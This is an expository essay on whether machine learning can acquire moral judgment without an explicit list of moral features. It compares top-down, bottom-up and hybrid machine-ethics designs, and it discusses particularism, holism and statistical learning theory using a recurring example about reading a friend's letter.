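# Whether machine learning can acquire moral judgment without an explicit account of moral features

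## What "without an explicit account of moral features" means

Machine learning is the part of artificial intelligence in which a computer system acquires an ability from data rather than from a programmer's step-by-step instructions. It has produced systems that recognise faces and translate between languages, although nobody has written down adequate rules for either task. Computer science and moral philosophy both bear on whether it can also produce moral judgment, the ability to tell right from wrong in particular cases. People have never agreed on a complete list of what makes acts right or wrong, so a designer who wants a machine to judge well may have to do without one. The question matters in practice because, as Railton (2020) points out in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, artificial systems increasingly pilot vehicles, help with care at home and take part in hiring and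 firing, work that people would not ordinarily entrust to someone insensitive to ethical concerns.

An everyday case shows the difficulty. Maya is alone in her friend Tom's kitchen, finds a letter addressed to him, and reads it. Most people would immediately say she should not have. If Tom had phoned and asked her to open it and read it to him, she did nothing wrong. If Tom has been missing for two days and the letter might show where he went, she may read it, and perhaps she ought to. If it was lying open and she read a line before looking away, she has little to apologise for, though reading the whole letter would be worse. The colour of the envelope and the day of the week make no difference. An article on the philosopher Joshua May in UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, gives a similar contrast: a surprise party can excuse lying to one's spouse,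 but deceit is no more acceptable on a Monday than on a Tuesday.

Tom's consent and the danger he may be in are morally relevant features, meaning facts about an act, agent or situation that count for or against a moral verdict. A verdict is the output that sorts the case, such as "permissible" or "wrong". People reach verdicts on the variants quickly, but listing the features is harder. Most would begin with consent and emergencies and run out of features long before the list covered the next variant. The age of the letter might matter too. NHSEB's *Dear Diary*, a teaching case for school ethics competitions, includes a similar question about a woman who has looked into her sister's diary: would what she should do now depend on whether the entry was written a day ago or a year ago? People can answer such a question well before they can give a reason for their answer.

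Specialists also find it hard to list the features that matter morally. Munch, in *Why the NSA didn't diminish your privacy*, asks what spying on someone in the shower, reading a diary and passing on a secret have in common. One prominent answer is that someone learns a truth about the victim. But a person who hides a camera in a house and never watches the footage also seems to violate the owner's right to privacy, as does a diary reader who reasons so badly that she draws only false conclusions. Munch proposes that such violations all involve inquiry, meaning steps taken to find something out, but then has to extend the proposal to cover a man who carelessly points an X-ray machine at a neighbour's wall with no wish to learn anything. At each stage, Munch judges the case first and then revises the account of what matters to fit that judgment.

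People do have some idea what they respond to. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, found that people gave an adequate reason 81% of the time for judging harmful acts worse than harmful omissions, but only 32% of the time for judging intended harm worse than harm foreseen as a side effect. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* reports that people choosing between options with several attributes described the weight they gave each attribute fairly accurately. But the letter case requires people to find the attributes themselves, which is harder.

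### What a designer can leave out

An explicit account of moral features is a stated list of what matters morally, with or without rules for weighing the items. A machine can lack such an account because its designer supplied no rules, because its designer supplied no list, or because nobody can say which features the working machine responds to. A system can have one of these omissions without the others.

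Cushman and Greene (2011), in *The Philosopher in the Theater*, define an explicit moral principle as a general rule that people can put into words and consciously reason with. An example is "Reading another person's letter is wrong unless the owner agrees or someone is in danger." Moral particularists, who hold that moral judgment does not depend on general principles, would not expect any such rule to hold up. A designer who shares their doubts, or who simply cannot find a good rule, can still supply the features. The designer could make a form with five boxes: whether the owner agreed, whether the envelope was sealed, whether anyone is in danger, how close the reader and the owner are, and whether the reader went looking for the letter. Someone fills in the form for a thousand cases and adds a verdict to each, and the system works out how to combine the boxes. Nobody has written a rule,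 but the designer has decided that only these five facts can matter. If the letter contains a plan to defraud Maya, the form has no box for that, so no amount of training on the form will make the system respond to it.

Leaving out the list is a larger step, because the system receives each case as a description in ordinary language or a recording of the scene, and training has to settle which of the many details matter. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers evaluate moral reasoning in AI, calls this the feature problem. According to the paper, a system cannot apply any norm until it has worked out what in the situation bears on the verdict, and researchers have no general method for that step. A designer could omit the list and still keep a rule for combining considerations, such as "Add up the weight of everything for and against the act, and permit it if the total is positive."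 That rule mentions neither consent nor danger, so training would have to identify such features.

In practice, an account of moral features can be partly explicit. A designer might put "violates the owner's privacy" on the list and let the machine learn from cases what counts as a violation, which leaves out the part of the account Munch finds difficult. Designers can also supply a list unintentionally by how they write their examples. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) describes how writers of short test stories keep only the details whose moral importance is unmistakable and choose verbs such as "steal" or "lie" that indicate what is at stake. In the sentence "Maya secretly opened Tom's private letter", the words "secretly" and "private" already identify much of what matters.

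What people can say about the system after training is a separate matter. Suppose a machine has learned from plain descriptions, with no list. Researchers might change only whether Tom agreed, in hundreds of stories, and find that the verdict changes too. They could then write "consent" on a list that the designer never supplied. Or they might be unable to find the grounds for the machine's verdicts, even though the verdicts are good. The form with five boxes has a similar problem, because its designer knows what went in but may be unable to say which boxes the trained system relies on or how they interact. A person who judges the letter cases well but cannot give reasons is in much the same position as a machine whose grounds nobody can state, and people do not usually deny that such a person can judge.

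Researchers call an approach top-down if designers write the rules or the list of moral features in advance, and bottom-up if they leave both to learning. The demanding version of the bottom-up project uses neither rules nor a list. Railton has something like this version in mind when he observes that successful programs for image recognition, translation and game playing do not rely on "preprogrammed feature detectors or policies".

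### How a machine learns from cases

Google's introduction to supervised learning describes a dataset as a collection of examples, each containing features and a label. The label is the answer the system should give. A feature here is any property of the input, so the colour of Tom's envelope counts as a feature just as his consent does. The data format does not specify which features matter morally.

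Most of the systems at issue are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions made of simple units in layers. A network's weights are the adjustable numbers that determine how strongly the output of one unit affects the next. They usually start out random, so the network's first outputs are useless. In training, a program feeds in some examples, measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. If *w* stands for all the weights and *L*(*w*) for the error, each step replaces *w* with *w* − η∇*L*(*w*), where ∇*L*(*w*) is the direction in which the error grows fastest and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The program repeats this many thousands or millions of times.

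The training procedure doesn't mention consent. But if it helps reduce the error, the weights may settle so that some pattern of activity appears inside the network exactly when the owner agreed. Consent is then a learned feature, meaning one that the network has come to represent through training. A layer's representation of the case is the pattern of activity with which it encodes that case.

A system that only stored ten thousand letter cases with their verdicts would get all of them right but be no use for a new one. Designers want the system to generalise, which means giving correct outputs for cases that were not in the training data. To measure this, they set some examples aside before training, as a held-out test set, and score the system on those alone. But these examples usually come from the same source as the rest and share its accidental patterns. Suppose that in every case collected,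 reading the letter was wrong exactly when the envelope was sealed. A network that responds only to seals will get a perfect score on the test, but will then output "wrong" when Maya opens a sealed letter at Tom's request. A shortcut is a property like this one, which accompanies the right answer in the data but isn't what makes it right.

The source of the error signal depends on the kind of learning. In supervised learning, people read stories about letters and label each story "wrong" or "permissible", and training adjusts the network to reproduce their labels. The labels contain a verdict but usually no reason for it.

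In self-supervised learning, nobody labels the data. The program hides part of the data, and the network predicts it from the rest. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, acquire much of their ability by predicting the next word in enormous quantities of text. Their training still includes moral opinions, because people write a great deal about what others should not have done. A network that predicts the sentence "she had no business opening it" is training on a moral judgment, whether or not anyone meant it as a lesson.

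In reinforcement learning, the system produces an action or an answer and receives a number called a reward, and training makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. The reward measures how good an output was but doesn't specify a better one. For a chatbot, the rewards may come from people who compare its answers, or from a second model trained to imitate such comparisons. Developers commonly combine all these methods in one system, and none of them requires anyone to list the features that matter.

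### What would count as success

Suppose a network agrees with human raters on 95 out of 100 held-out letter cases. At a minimum, the network predicts what people say. That is an accomplishment, but people's opinions can be wrong. If the raters all come from a community in which a husband may open his wife's letters as he pleases, a perfect predictor will label that "permissible". The network may also reach its predictions through a shortcut such as the seal.

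A more ambitious description is that the network responds to the features that justify the verdict. Its output should change when Tom's consent does, stay the same when the envelope turns from blue to white, and remain sound when consent, danger and friendship occur in combinations absent from the training data. Railton characterises sensitivity to ethical concerns as a robust and reliable capacity to detect ethically relevant features and respond appropriately to them. Haas, Bridgers and Manzini, in a 2026 *Nature* paper that May co-wrote, ask how researchers could test language models for moral competence. May describes moral performance as producing morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence as producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. According to *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), ethics benchmarks are typically designed to measure performance.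 Performance also differs from predicting people's verdicts, because a system that matches those verdicts produces appropriate outputs only where the people are right.

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) lists, in order, the abilities needed to respond to the right features: identifying the relevant facts, turning them into moral considerations, weighing considerations that conflict, and recommending an action that fits the weighing. Maya must notice that Tom has not been home for two days, see this as a reason to open the letter, weigh it against his privacy, and decide whether to open it. A failure at the first step undermines all the later ones, so *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) treats moral sensitivity, the ability to pick out the morally relevant features of a situation, as the foundation of moral competence.

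Moral outlooks differ, which raises the question of who decides which features justify a verdict. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* raises this problem for researchers who score models by comparison with human experts. It argues that this method does not carry over to systems meant to serve people with plural values, and proposes looking for structural conditions of competence instead. Disagreement between outlooks makes responsiveness harder to measure than prediction, but the two are still different. Outlooks that disagree about husbands and wives can still agree that the colour of the envelope is irrelevant, and a system whose verdicts depended on it would be at fault by the standards of each.

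The strongest description is that the network judges morally. A smoke alarm responds to the right thing, smoke, but doesn't believe there is a fire. Someone who judges that Maya acted wrongly takes Tom's lack of consent as a reason, can defend or withdraw the verdict, and is answerable for it. Philosophers disagree about which of these moral judgment requires, and whether it also requires understanding, feeling or responsibility. Railton separates the question of responsiveness from the question of whether a machine could have experiences or emotions like those of human moral agents, so a positive answer to one would not settle the other. The stronger of the three accomplishments also don't always include the weaker ones, since a recluse with sound moral judgment may be very bad at predicting what the neighbours will say about the letter.

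The question is whether a machine trained on cases, text or rewards, without being given rules or a list of features, can learn to respond to the features that justify people's verdicts rather than only predict those verdicts. It would have to do this even in situations unlike any it trained on. A further question is whether such a machine would be judging morally or doing something else that gives the same answers.

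## Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid moral machines

In an interview in the Austrian Ministry of Defence's *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010), the philosopher Colin Allen recalled that he began in machine ethics, the field that tries to build moral decision-making into computers and robots, by asking whether a computer could work out what Kant's or Bentham's theory requires. He and Wendell Wallach, who works on technology and ethics at Yale, later called this the top-down approach. *Artificial Morality* (2005), by Allen, Smit and Wallach, compared it with bottom-up and hybrid approaches and discussed what would count as success for each. Wallach and Allen developed the comparison in their book *Moral Machines* (2009).

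Wallach (2007), in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*, describes a top-down machine as one whose control system applies a comprehensive ethical theory, such as utilitarianism or the golden rule, to each possible course of action. A bottom-up machine starts without a theory and has to discover right conduct. Its designers create an environment in which it tries things out and is rewarded for praiseworthy behaviour, or in which many simulated agents compete and the program copies the most successful with small changes. Wallach compares this with Aristotle's emphasis on learning virtue from experience. Training on cases that people have judged, the approach most relevant to this report, is also bottom-up.

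A moral theory is attractive because it covers every case in advance. If someone could state the right principles, a machine would only have to compute whether an action satisfies them. But philosophers do not agree on the principles. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, add that the proposed principles often recommend incompatible actions or none at all, and that some cannot be computed because an action's consequences have no end. *Moral Machines* concludes that top-down theorising is "computationally unworkable for real-time decisions". Bottom-up methods avoid choosing a theory first, and Wallach expects any skills they produce to fit well into the rest of the system. But these methods are slow, and it is unclear what goal the designers should set. Allen and his co-authors think that imitating child development might be the most feasible route, but they doubt it would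 be dependable for machines because childhood does not reliably produce moral adults.

These weaknesses are the main reason for combining the approaches. Engineers already combine top-down analysis of a complex task with bottom-up assembly of its parts, and *Moral Machines* draws a parallel with the virtues. A designer can describe honesty in words, for example, but people become honest largely through practice.

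Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Moral Machines* objects that the book gives up on top-down design too early. The reviewer cites the computer scientists Pereira and Saptawijaya, who found that the judgments many populations share about runaway trolleys are consistent with the principle of double effect, which allows some harms as foreseen side effects but forbids the same harms as means. They wrote the principle as a logic program that can give an understandable rationale for each choice. The program also shows that top-down design doesn't require a complete theory of ethics if the machine's job is narrow enough.

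### A top-down program at work

Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, describe JEREMY, a top-down program simple enough to follow by hand. It implements Jeremy Bentham's hedonistic act utilitarianism, on which the right action is the one likely to produce the greatest net pleasure, counting everyone affected equally. The user enters the possible actions and the people each would affect, then picks one of five levels of pleasure or displeasure for each person and one of three levels of likelihood. The program converts the pleasure levels to 2, 1, 0, −1 or −2 and the likelihoods to 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. For each action, it multiplies each person's pleasure by its likelihood and adds the results. JEREMY recommends the action with the highest total.

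Suppose Maya consults JEREMY about whether to open Tom's letter. She enters two actions, opening it and leaving it alone, and two people, herself and Tom. Opening it would very likely be somewhat pleasurable for her, which gives 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. It would be very displeasurable for Tom, but only if he found out, which she rates as not very likely, giving 0.2 × −2 = −0.4. The total for opening the letter is 0.4. She expects leaving it alone to affect no one, so its total is 0, and JEREMY recommends that she open the letter.

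Most people would reject this answer, although the arithmetic is correct. If Maya changes only her rating of Tom's displeasure, to somewhat likely, his contribution becomes −1.0, the total falls to −0.2, and the recommendation reverses. It also reverses if she keeps her original entries but remembers to include the person who wrote the letter. A sender who is somewhat likely to be somewhat displeased contributes −0.5, which brings the total to −0.1.

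People supplied everything in this calculation except the arithmetic. The designers followed Bentham in using pleasure and its likelihood as the features, so Tom's lack of consent can affect the result only through how he would feel. Maya supplied the measurements and decided which actions and people to include. The designers also set the weights. They scored "very pleasurable" as 2 and "somewhat pleasurable" as 1, so one very pleased person counts exactly as much as two mildly pleased ones. Bentham's theory does not specify these scores, and a different scale could give a different verdict.

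Anderson and her colleagues claim only that a machine could follow the theory at least as well as a person with the same data, because it would do the arithmetic strictly and could be impartial. That claim is plausible, but the person still has to notice what is at stake. They also think the theory is inadequate because it could permit killing one person to save five, and they went on to build a different kind of system.

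### Conflicting duties and the judgment to apply them

A designer who finds a single principle too crude can add more, but several principles can conflict. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) illustrates this with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to injure a human or allow one to come to harm, and require it to obey human orders. The laws give no usable instruction when a robot can protect a victim only by injuring the attacker, or when one person orders it to go to the United States and another to the United Kingdom. The philosopher W. D. Ross proposed seven duties, including keeping promises, returning favours and not harming others, and allowed a stronger duty to override a weaker one. He left intuition to decide which duty is stronger in a given case. Anderson and colleagues observe that someone could then rationalise almost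 anything by declaring the convenient duty the most important.

Applying a principle takes judgment even when it conflicts with no other principle. A machine programmed with "Respect people's autonomy" still has to decide whether someone's distracted "go ahead" while on the phone was permission to read their letter. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg consider concepts such as justice, fidelity and autonomy too vague to program. A related objection, inspired by the philosopher Julia Annas, is that top-down design resembles a computer manual, which someone can follow without any wisdom about the subject. People would not trust a doctor who looked up whom to treat first in an ethical manual. They would want someone with experience of such decisions.

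The best case for top-down design, despite these difficulties, is that it makes machines more predictable and easier to scrutinize. People who know which principles govern a machine know something important about how it will behave. The programmers of Deep Blue, for example, could not predict the chess computer's individual moves, but they had good reason to expect moves that tended towards winning. People who wrote a machine's decision procedure can also find out why it acted as it did more easily than people whose machine keeps revising its own procedure.

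The same defence responds to the objections. When principles conflict, designers can weight them based on their own considered intuitions. Ross thought people could have only probable opinions about such conflicts, so it would be odd to hold machines to a higher standard. When a theory is too demanding to compute, designers can treat it as the standard of success and give the machine simpler rules that almost always meet it. The comparison with a manual requires a larger concession, that designers use top-down machines only where the ethical answers are fairly uncontroversial and leave hard cases to people.

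This defence is stronger on scrutability than on predictability. Anyone who inspects JEREMY's calculation can see that Tom's probable ignorance decided the advice. But someone who knew the program's rule but not Maya's entries could not have predicted that advice, because a single estimate was enough to reverse it. The restriction to easy cases also assumes that somebody can tell when a case is easy. Whether someone may open a friend's sealed letter looks uncontroversial until the friend has been missing for two days, and a machine whose rules don't cover missing persons will still treat the case as easy.

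### What learning from cases risks

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg sketch a thoroughly bottom-up project. Perhaps a thousand people would each describe a hundred moral problems in their own words and say which option is wrong, then judge a hundred problems that others had written. A network would train on 90% of the scenarios and be tested on the remaining 10%. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg call this learning "unsupervised" because nobody tells the system which features matter. The more usual term is supervised learning, since the participants' verdicts serve as labels.

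Without a list of moral features, the system has to consider every word, down to the difference between "a" and "the", in case it helps to predict the verdict. That takes an enormous amount of data. The resulting system may predict which acts people will call wrong without giving any reason they would recognise. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg think this opacity is especially serious in law, war and medicine, where those affected deserve to know why a decision went against them.

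Song and Yeung (2022), in *A Pluralist Hybrid Model For Moral AIs*, point out that some opacity is harmless. When the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, some of its moves baffled expert commentators, which is an advantage in a game. Opacity is a problem in moral matters because observers who can't understand a surprising action can't tell whether it comes from a fault or from some new principle the system learned from its data. One reply is that people often can't give their reasons either, but they can at least question one another and hold one another responsible. A more useful reply is that researchers can test a system by varying one detail at a time, although this works only for details they think of.

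Inherited bias is the other standard objection. A system that learns from ordinary people's verdicts will also learn their prejudices, and may reinforce them. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg reply that designers can withhold information that should not matter, such as a patient's race. They admit this is not enough, because a postal code can stand in for race. Designers can also compare how the system treats black and white patients who are otherwise alike, and correct for any difference. Both remedies are sensible, but they depend on someone having stated that race is morally irrelevant. A designer who wants to remove bias therefore needs at least part of an explicit account, namely a list of features that must not affect the verdict.

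Song and Yeung also object that a future case may turn on a feature that never appeared in the training cases. More careful data collection would not solve this, because no collection of cases can contain every feature that might matter. The objection applies equally to a written list of features, which can also be incomplete. A system that learns from whole descriptions at least receives the unforeseen detail, but only testing can show whether it responds correctly. Some researchers still favor the bottom-up approach. Stenseke argues in a thesis at Lund University that moral machines should develop from the bottom up, and Delphi's developers, who trained the model on 1.7 million moral judgments, defended learning from people's verdicts on everyday situations.

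### Designs in between

Anderson and her colleagues followed JEREMY with MedEthEx, a program that keeps stated duties but uses machine learning to find the rule for resolving conflicts between them. It deals with one dilemma, in which a patient has refused a treatment and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. An ethicist rates how far each option satisfies or violates the duties to avoid harm, do good and respect autonomy, and says which option is right. The program then searches for conditions that fit all the correct answers and none of the incorrect ones. Trained on four of the 18 possible cases, it learned a principle that also covered the other 14. Under this principle, the health worker should challenge the refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow any harm or deprive the patient of a great deal of benefit.

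MedEthEx learned a principle for ranking duties that is a short set of inequalities anyone can read. Song and Yeung's complaint that nobody knows the parameters behind a machine-learned ranking of duties therefore doesn't apply to it. Their other complaint, that such a system may absorb people's prejudices, is stronger, because human experts supplied every rating and verdict.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg also supply features and learn how they combine, but they get the features from the public. Their test case is allocating kidneys for transplant, which roughly 100,000 people in the United States are waiting for. They first ask people, including doctors and hospital administrators, which facts about patients should and should not influence who gets a kidney. They edit the answers to remove vagueness and repetition, add features that ethicists have proposed, and ask new participants to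 check the result. This sorts the features into those people consider relevant, those they consider irrelevant, and those they disagree about. In early surveys, almost all participants wanted urgency, time on the waiting list and the likelihood of success to count, and the vast majority wanted race, religion and wealth not to count. They disagreed about criminal records and the number of dependants.

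The researchers infer the weights from participants' choices, because people are apparently better at naming relevant features than at reporting how much each should count. Participants decide which of two imaginary patients gets a kidney when some features favour one patient and the rest favour the other. They can also choose to flip a coin, which shows which differences they consider too small to matter. Ten features that can each favour either patient allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, so the researchers ask only about the most informative ones. They then use machine learning to find which features actually influence a participant's choices, how those features interact, and which model best predicts that person's verdicts on new pairs.

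The model can let features interact rather than simply adding them up. Five dependent children may count in a patient's favour, but count for less or for nothing if the patient has a conviction for child abuse. Machine learning may capture more such interactions than people can describe, but, as with the form about Tom's letter, only among the features on the list.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want to do more than predict what people say. A surgeon choosing a transplant recipient may be tired, rushed and fonder of one patient than another. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose to estimate what the surgeon would decide if informed, rational and impartial, by measuring how verdicts change when participants receive more information or have fewer features to keep in mind at once. This would correct some of what people would themselves consider errors. It would not establish which features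 really matter, and they say explicitly that no survey can, but they treat the corrected verdicts as evidence about what is right.

Song and Yeung propose an explicit program that contains several moral rules and makes the decisions, while a learning system estimates the quantities the rules require. One rule might select the action with the greatest expected benefit. Another, called maximin, selects the action whose worst outcome is least bad, and a third accepts any action whose outcomes are all good enough. Maximising expected benefit requires probabilities and precise measures of welfare, whereas maximin requires only a ranking of outcomes. Under the proposal, the machine follows a rule when the information needed for that rule is available or easy to obtain.

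This arrangement lets people trace which rule the machine applied and what values it used, but not how the learning system arrived at those values. Its weak point is the method of selection, because the ease of obtaining information is not a moral reason to rely on it. Maya can easily estimate how much she would enjoy Tom's letter and may be unable to find out whether he would mind, but that doesn't make her enjoyment more important. Song and Yeung acknowledge that their system could select a rule that leads to disaster, or several rules that conflict. They reply that a machine with only one theory carries comparable risks, and that the most extreme rules will rarely apply because the information they need is rarely available. The second reply is a prediction that they do not test.

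*Learning Machine Morality through Experience and Interaction* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) places existing work on a continuum from entirely imposed to entirely inferred morality. Logical rules that designers write into a system are at the imposed end. Systems that infer moral preferences from human behaviour, such as people's comparisons of a chatbot's answers, are at the inferred end. The paper observes that developers have recently moved towards the inferred end, and argues that too little work lies between the two. It recommends that designers state moral objectives in a form people can interpret, then let the system learn by trial and error how to meet them.

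One example uses reinforcement learning in social dilemmas, situations in which each participant gains by acting selfishly but all do better if they cooperate. The designer adds a moral term to the reward, which might subtract points when an agent exploits a cooperative partner. The system has no rule about what to do at each turn, but the designer has decided what counts as exploitation and how many points to subtract. A second example adds a safety shield, which restricts the actions a learning system may take. A third, Constitutional AI, uses written principles to guide the training of a language model.

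### What each design leaves out

The continuum measures how much morality people impose on the machine, but two designs near the middle can leave out different things. The kidney method starts with given features and learns their weights, while Song and Yeung's method starts with given rules and learns the measurements. The table compares the main designs by the three omissions distinguished earlier: rules, a list of features, and a statement of what the working system responds to.

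| Design | Does the designer supply rules? | Does the designer supply a list of features? | Can people say what the working system responds to? |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEREMY | Yes, a formula for net pleasure | Yes, pleasure and its likelihood | Yes, from the user's entries |
| MedEthEx | No, the program learns them | Yes, three duties | Yes, from the learned principle |
| Kidney method | No, the model learns how features combine | Yes, drawn from surveys | Largely, if the model is readable |
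| Pluralist hybrid | Yes, several, with a method of selection | Yes, the information each rule uses | Partly, since the estimates remain opaque |
| Reinforcement learning with a moral reward | A formula for the reward, but no rules of conduct | Yes, those in the formula | The reward is known, but the learned behaviour needs testing |
| Learning from plain descriptions and verdicts | No | No | Only through further investigation |

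Only the last design leaves out both the rules and the list. The Andersons later moved some way towards it in *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics* (Anderson and Anderson, 2011), where their system learned the duties and features as well as the decision principle. But it learned them through a dialogue with ethicists, so the features still came from people who could put them into words.

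## Whether right and wrong form a pattern that can be learned

A system that learns from cases and verdicts alone can judge new cases well only if wrong acts share something it can detect. Otherwise, past verdicts would be no guide to new cases. Moral philosophers have long argued about whether wrong acts do share something, mostly to learn whether morality has principles. Few had machines in mind, but whether a system can learn moral judgment this way depends on much the same facts.

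Almost everyone in the debate accepts supervenience, the claim that two cases cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way. If Maya did wrong in reading Tom's letter and another woman did nothing wrong in reading her friend's, the cases must differ in some other way, such as a phone call giving permission. People hold one another to this when they argue. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, repeats two examples: defenders of abortion must explain why they oppose infanticide, and people who object to contraception as unnatural must explain why they don't object to spectacles.

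Supervenience means that the correct verdict is a function of the facts, so two cases with the same complete description can't have different verdicts. This helps a learner less than it seems to, because the function might be just an enormous table with a line for each possible situation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), particularists and generalists usually refuse to call such a table a moral principle, since much of its content may be irrelevant and it explains nothing. A learner also couldn't use the table to judge a situation whose line was missing.

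Real descriptions are never complete. *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (Jackson, Pettit and Smith, 2000) describes someone who judges an act wrong on learning that it broke a promise, right on learning that breaking the promise was necessary to save a life, and wrong again on learning that many more people died as a result. Three people who heard the story up to different points could each give a sensible verdict, and a system trained on their verdicts would receive the labels "wrong", "right" and "wrong" for the same act.

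### Holism about reasons

One could say that the broken promise counts against the act throughout that story and that other facts sometimes outweigh it. Holism about reasons is the more radical idea that a fact which counts in favour of an act in one case may count against it, or not at all, in another. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the fact that a remark is funny is a reason to make it in some company, a reason to keep quiet in other company, and irrelevant elsewhere. Particularists say that a receptive audience *enables* the humour to be a reason, that offensiveness may *defeat* it, so that the humour carries no weight, and that an unduly sombre mood may *intensify* it.

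Atomists think that a feature always counts the same way, for or against an act, even when it seems to switch. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* compares atomism and holism using a bluffing game whose rules allow players to lie to each other. A holist can say that lying is no reason against a move in this game, and may even be a reason for it because it makes the game more exciting. An atomist can say that the lie still counts against the move but matters less than the players' harmless pleasure. Some atomists concede that lying doesn't always count against an act, and insist only that dishonesty, or cruelty, always counts the same way. Holists offer as counterexamples a spy who is too honest and a platoon leader who trains his soldiers relentlessly because they are about to go into battle.

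A designer doesn't have to settle this dispute, because a formula can accommodate holism quite easily. Let *F* be 1 if a remark is funny and 0 if it isn't, let *M* be 1 if the company is in mourning and 0 if it isn't, and let *s* be the strength of the case for speaking:

*s* = *F* − 2*FM*

A funny remark scores 1 in ordinary company and −1 among mourners, while a dull one scores 0 in both. The product *FM* is an interaction term, which equals 1 only when both features are present. Funniness contributes 1 − 2*M* to the score, so whether it raises or lowers the score depends on the company. If *M* can also fall between 0 and 1, for partly solemn occasions, funniness contributes nothing when *M* is 0.5. The formula therefore allows funniness to count for a remark, against it, or neither, which are the three possibilities in the definition of holism.

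A learner that does not know this formula can start with the general form *s* = *a* + *bF* + *cM* + *dFM*. One scored example of each combination of features is enough to find the four unknown numbers, which are *a* = 0, *b* = 1, *c* = 0 and *d* = −2. A model that only added up fixed weights, without the interaction term *dFM*, could not fit these examples, because *b* would have to be 1 in ordinary company and −1 among mourners. A neural network can represent interactions, and its designer does not have to specify in advance which features interact.

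Schroeder (2007), in *A Matter of Principle*, makes the point without algebra. An exceptionless generalisation can specify when a feature counts for an act, when it counts against it and when it doesn't count. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, admits that he was sometimes "rash enough to claim" that holism makes moral principles impossible. He later held that holism would make any true principles "cosmic accidents". That should not prevent a machine from learning them, because it can use a true generalisation whether or not anything explains it. Schroeder suspects that Dancy is really objecting to the idea that every reason derives from something that is a reason in its own right, whatever the circumstances. If so, Dancy's objection is to a view about why acts are wrong, and a machine could learn which acts are wrong without any such view.

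### The kind of holism that would prevent learning

Suppose that 40 yes-or-no features can matter, and that each combination of them has an effect unrelated to the effects of its parts. The formula then needs a term for each of the 2⁴⁰ combinations, about 1.1 trillion, and a learner needs a separate example for each. *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* points out that there are 2 to the power of 2⁴⁰ ways to sort such cases into two groups. A learner that assumes nothing about which way is correct has to see every case. If only pairs of features interact, however, the formula has 821 terms: a constant, 40 for single features and 780 for pairs. A few thousand examples might then be plenty.

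Statistical learning theory, the mathematics of when learning from examples works, provides a measure of this difference. Harman and Kulkarni (2011) explain in *Statistical learning theory as a framework for the philosophy of induction* that a class of rules is learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. The VC dimension is the largest number of cases that the rules in the class can sort in every possible way. When a class contains a rule for every way of sorting the examples, finding a rule that fits them provides no information about the next case. With 40 features, the class of rules that weigh single features and pairs of features has a VC dimension of 821. The class of all rules for those features has a VC dimension of 2⁴⁰, which is finite but too large for learning to be practical. If the number of features is unlimited, the VC dimension of the class of all rules is infinite.

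Interaction between features does not by itself make morality impossible to learn. Suppose an act were wrong whenever an odd number of 40 features were present. Changing any one feature would reverse the verdict, which is about as holistic as morality could be, but the rule fits in a sentence. Learning becomes impossible when a feature's effect in one setting is no guide to its effect in any other. Few particularists think morality is like that. Many accept that pain is generally bad, and Dancy has suggested that pain's being bad needs no further explanation, while something must explain any case in which it is not bad.

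### The argument from patterns

Particularists think that the moral status of an act does not depend on principles. A rule against killing has an exception for self-defence, which has its own exception for people who overreact, and particularists see no reason why the series should end. They also reject contributory standards, which are principles, such as "lying counts against an act", on which a feature counts for or against an act without settling the overall verdict.

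Some support this position with shapelessness, the claim that the things a moral term applies to have nothing in common that can be described in non-moral terms. Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* quotes an example from the philosopher Margaret Little. It can be cruel to kick a dog, to tease someone who is easily hurt, or to forget a friend when sending out party invitations, but it isn't cruel to cause pain by performing a spinal tap. Little thinks nobody can say what the cruel acts have in common without using the concept of cruelty.

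Jackson, Pettit and Smith object that if shapelessness were true, people could never have learned moral words. The argument runs as follows:

1. People learn "right" and "wrong" from a finite number of cases.
2. They go on to apply both words correctly to cases they have never met.
3. They could not do this unless the acts that each word covers had a descriptive pattern in common, which learners pick up.
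4. So those acts do have a pattern in common, and shapelessness is false.

The first premise is hard to deny because the learner's life is finite. Some experimental philosophers doubt the second, because people's moral judgments may be too incoherent to count as mastery of anything. Tsu notes that defenders of shapelessness do not make this objection; they attack the third premise instead.

The pattern may consist of overlapping features rather than a single property. Wittgenstein thought that games have only overlapping resemblances, with one pair of games sharing a feature *F*₁, another pair sharing *F*₂, and no feature common to all. Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that all games then share the property of having *F*₁ or *F*₂ or some other feature in the series. A list of these features may help us recognise a game that someone invents tomorrow. The reply can still look like a trick, since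 it is equally true that every game is tennis or chess or one of the other games, but a list of known games is no help with a new one.

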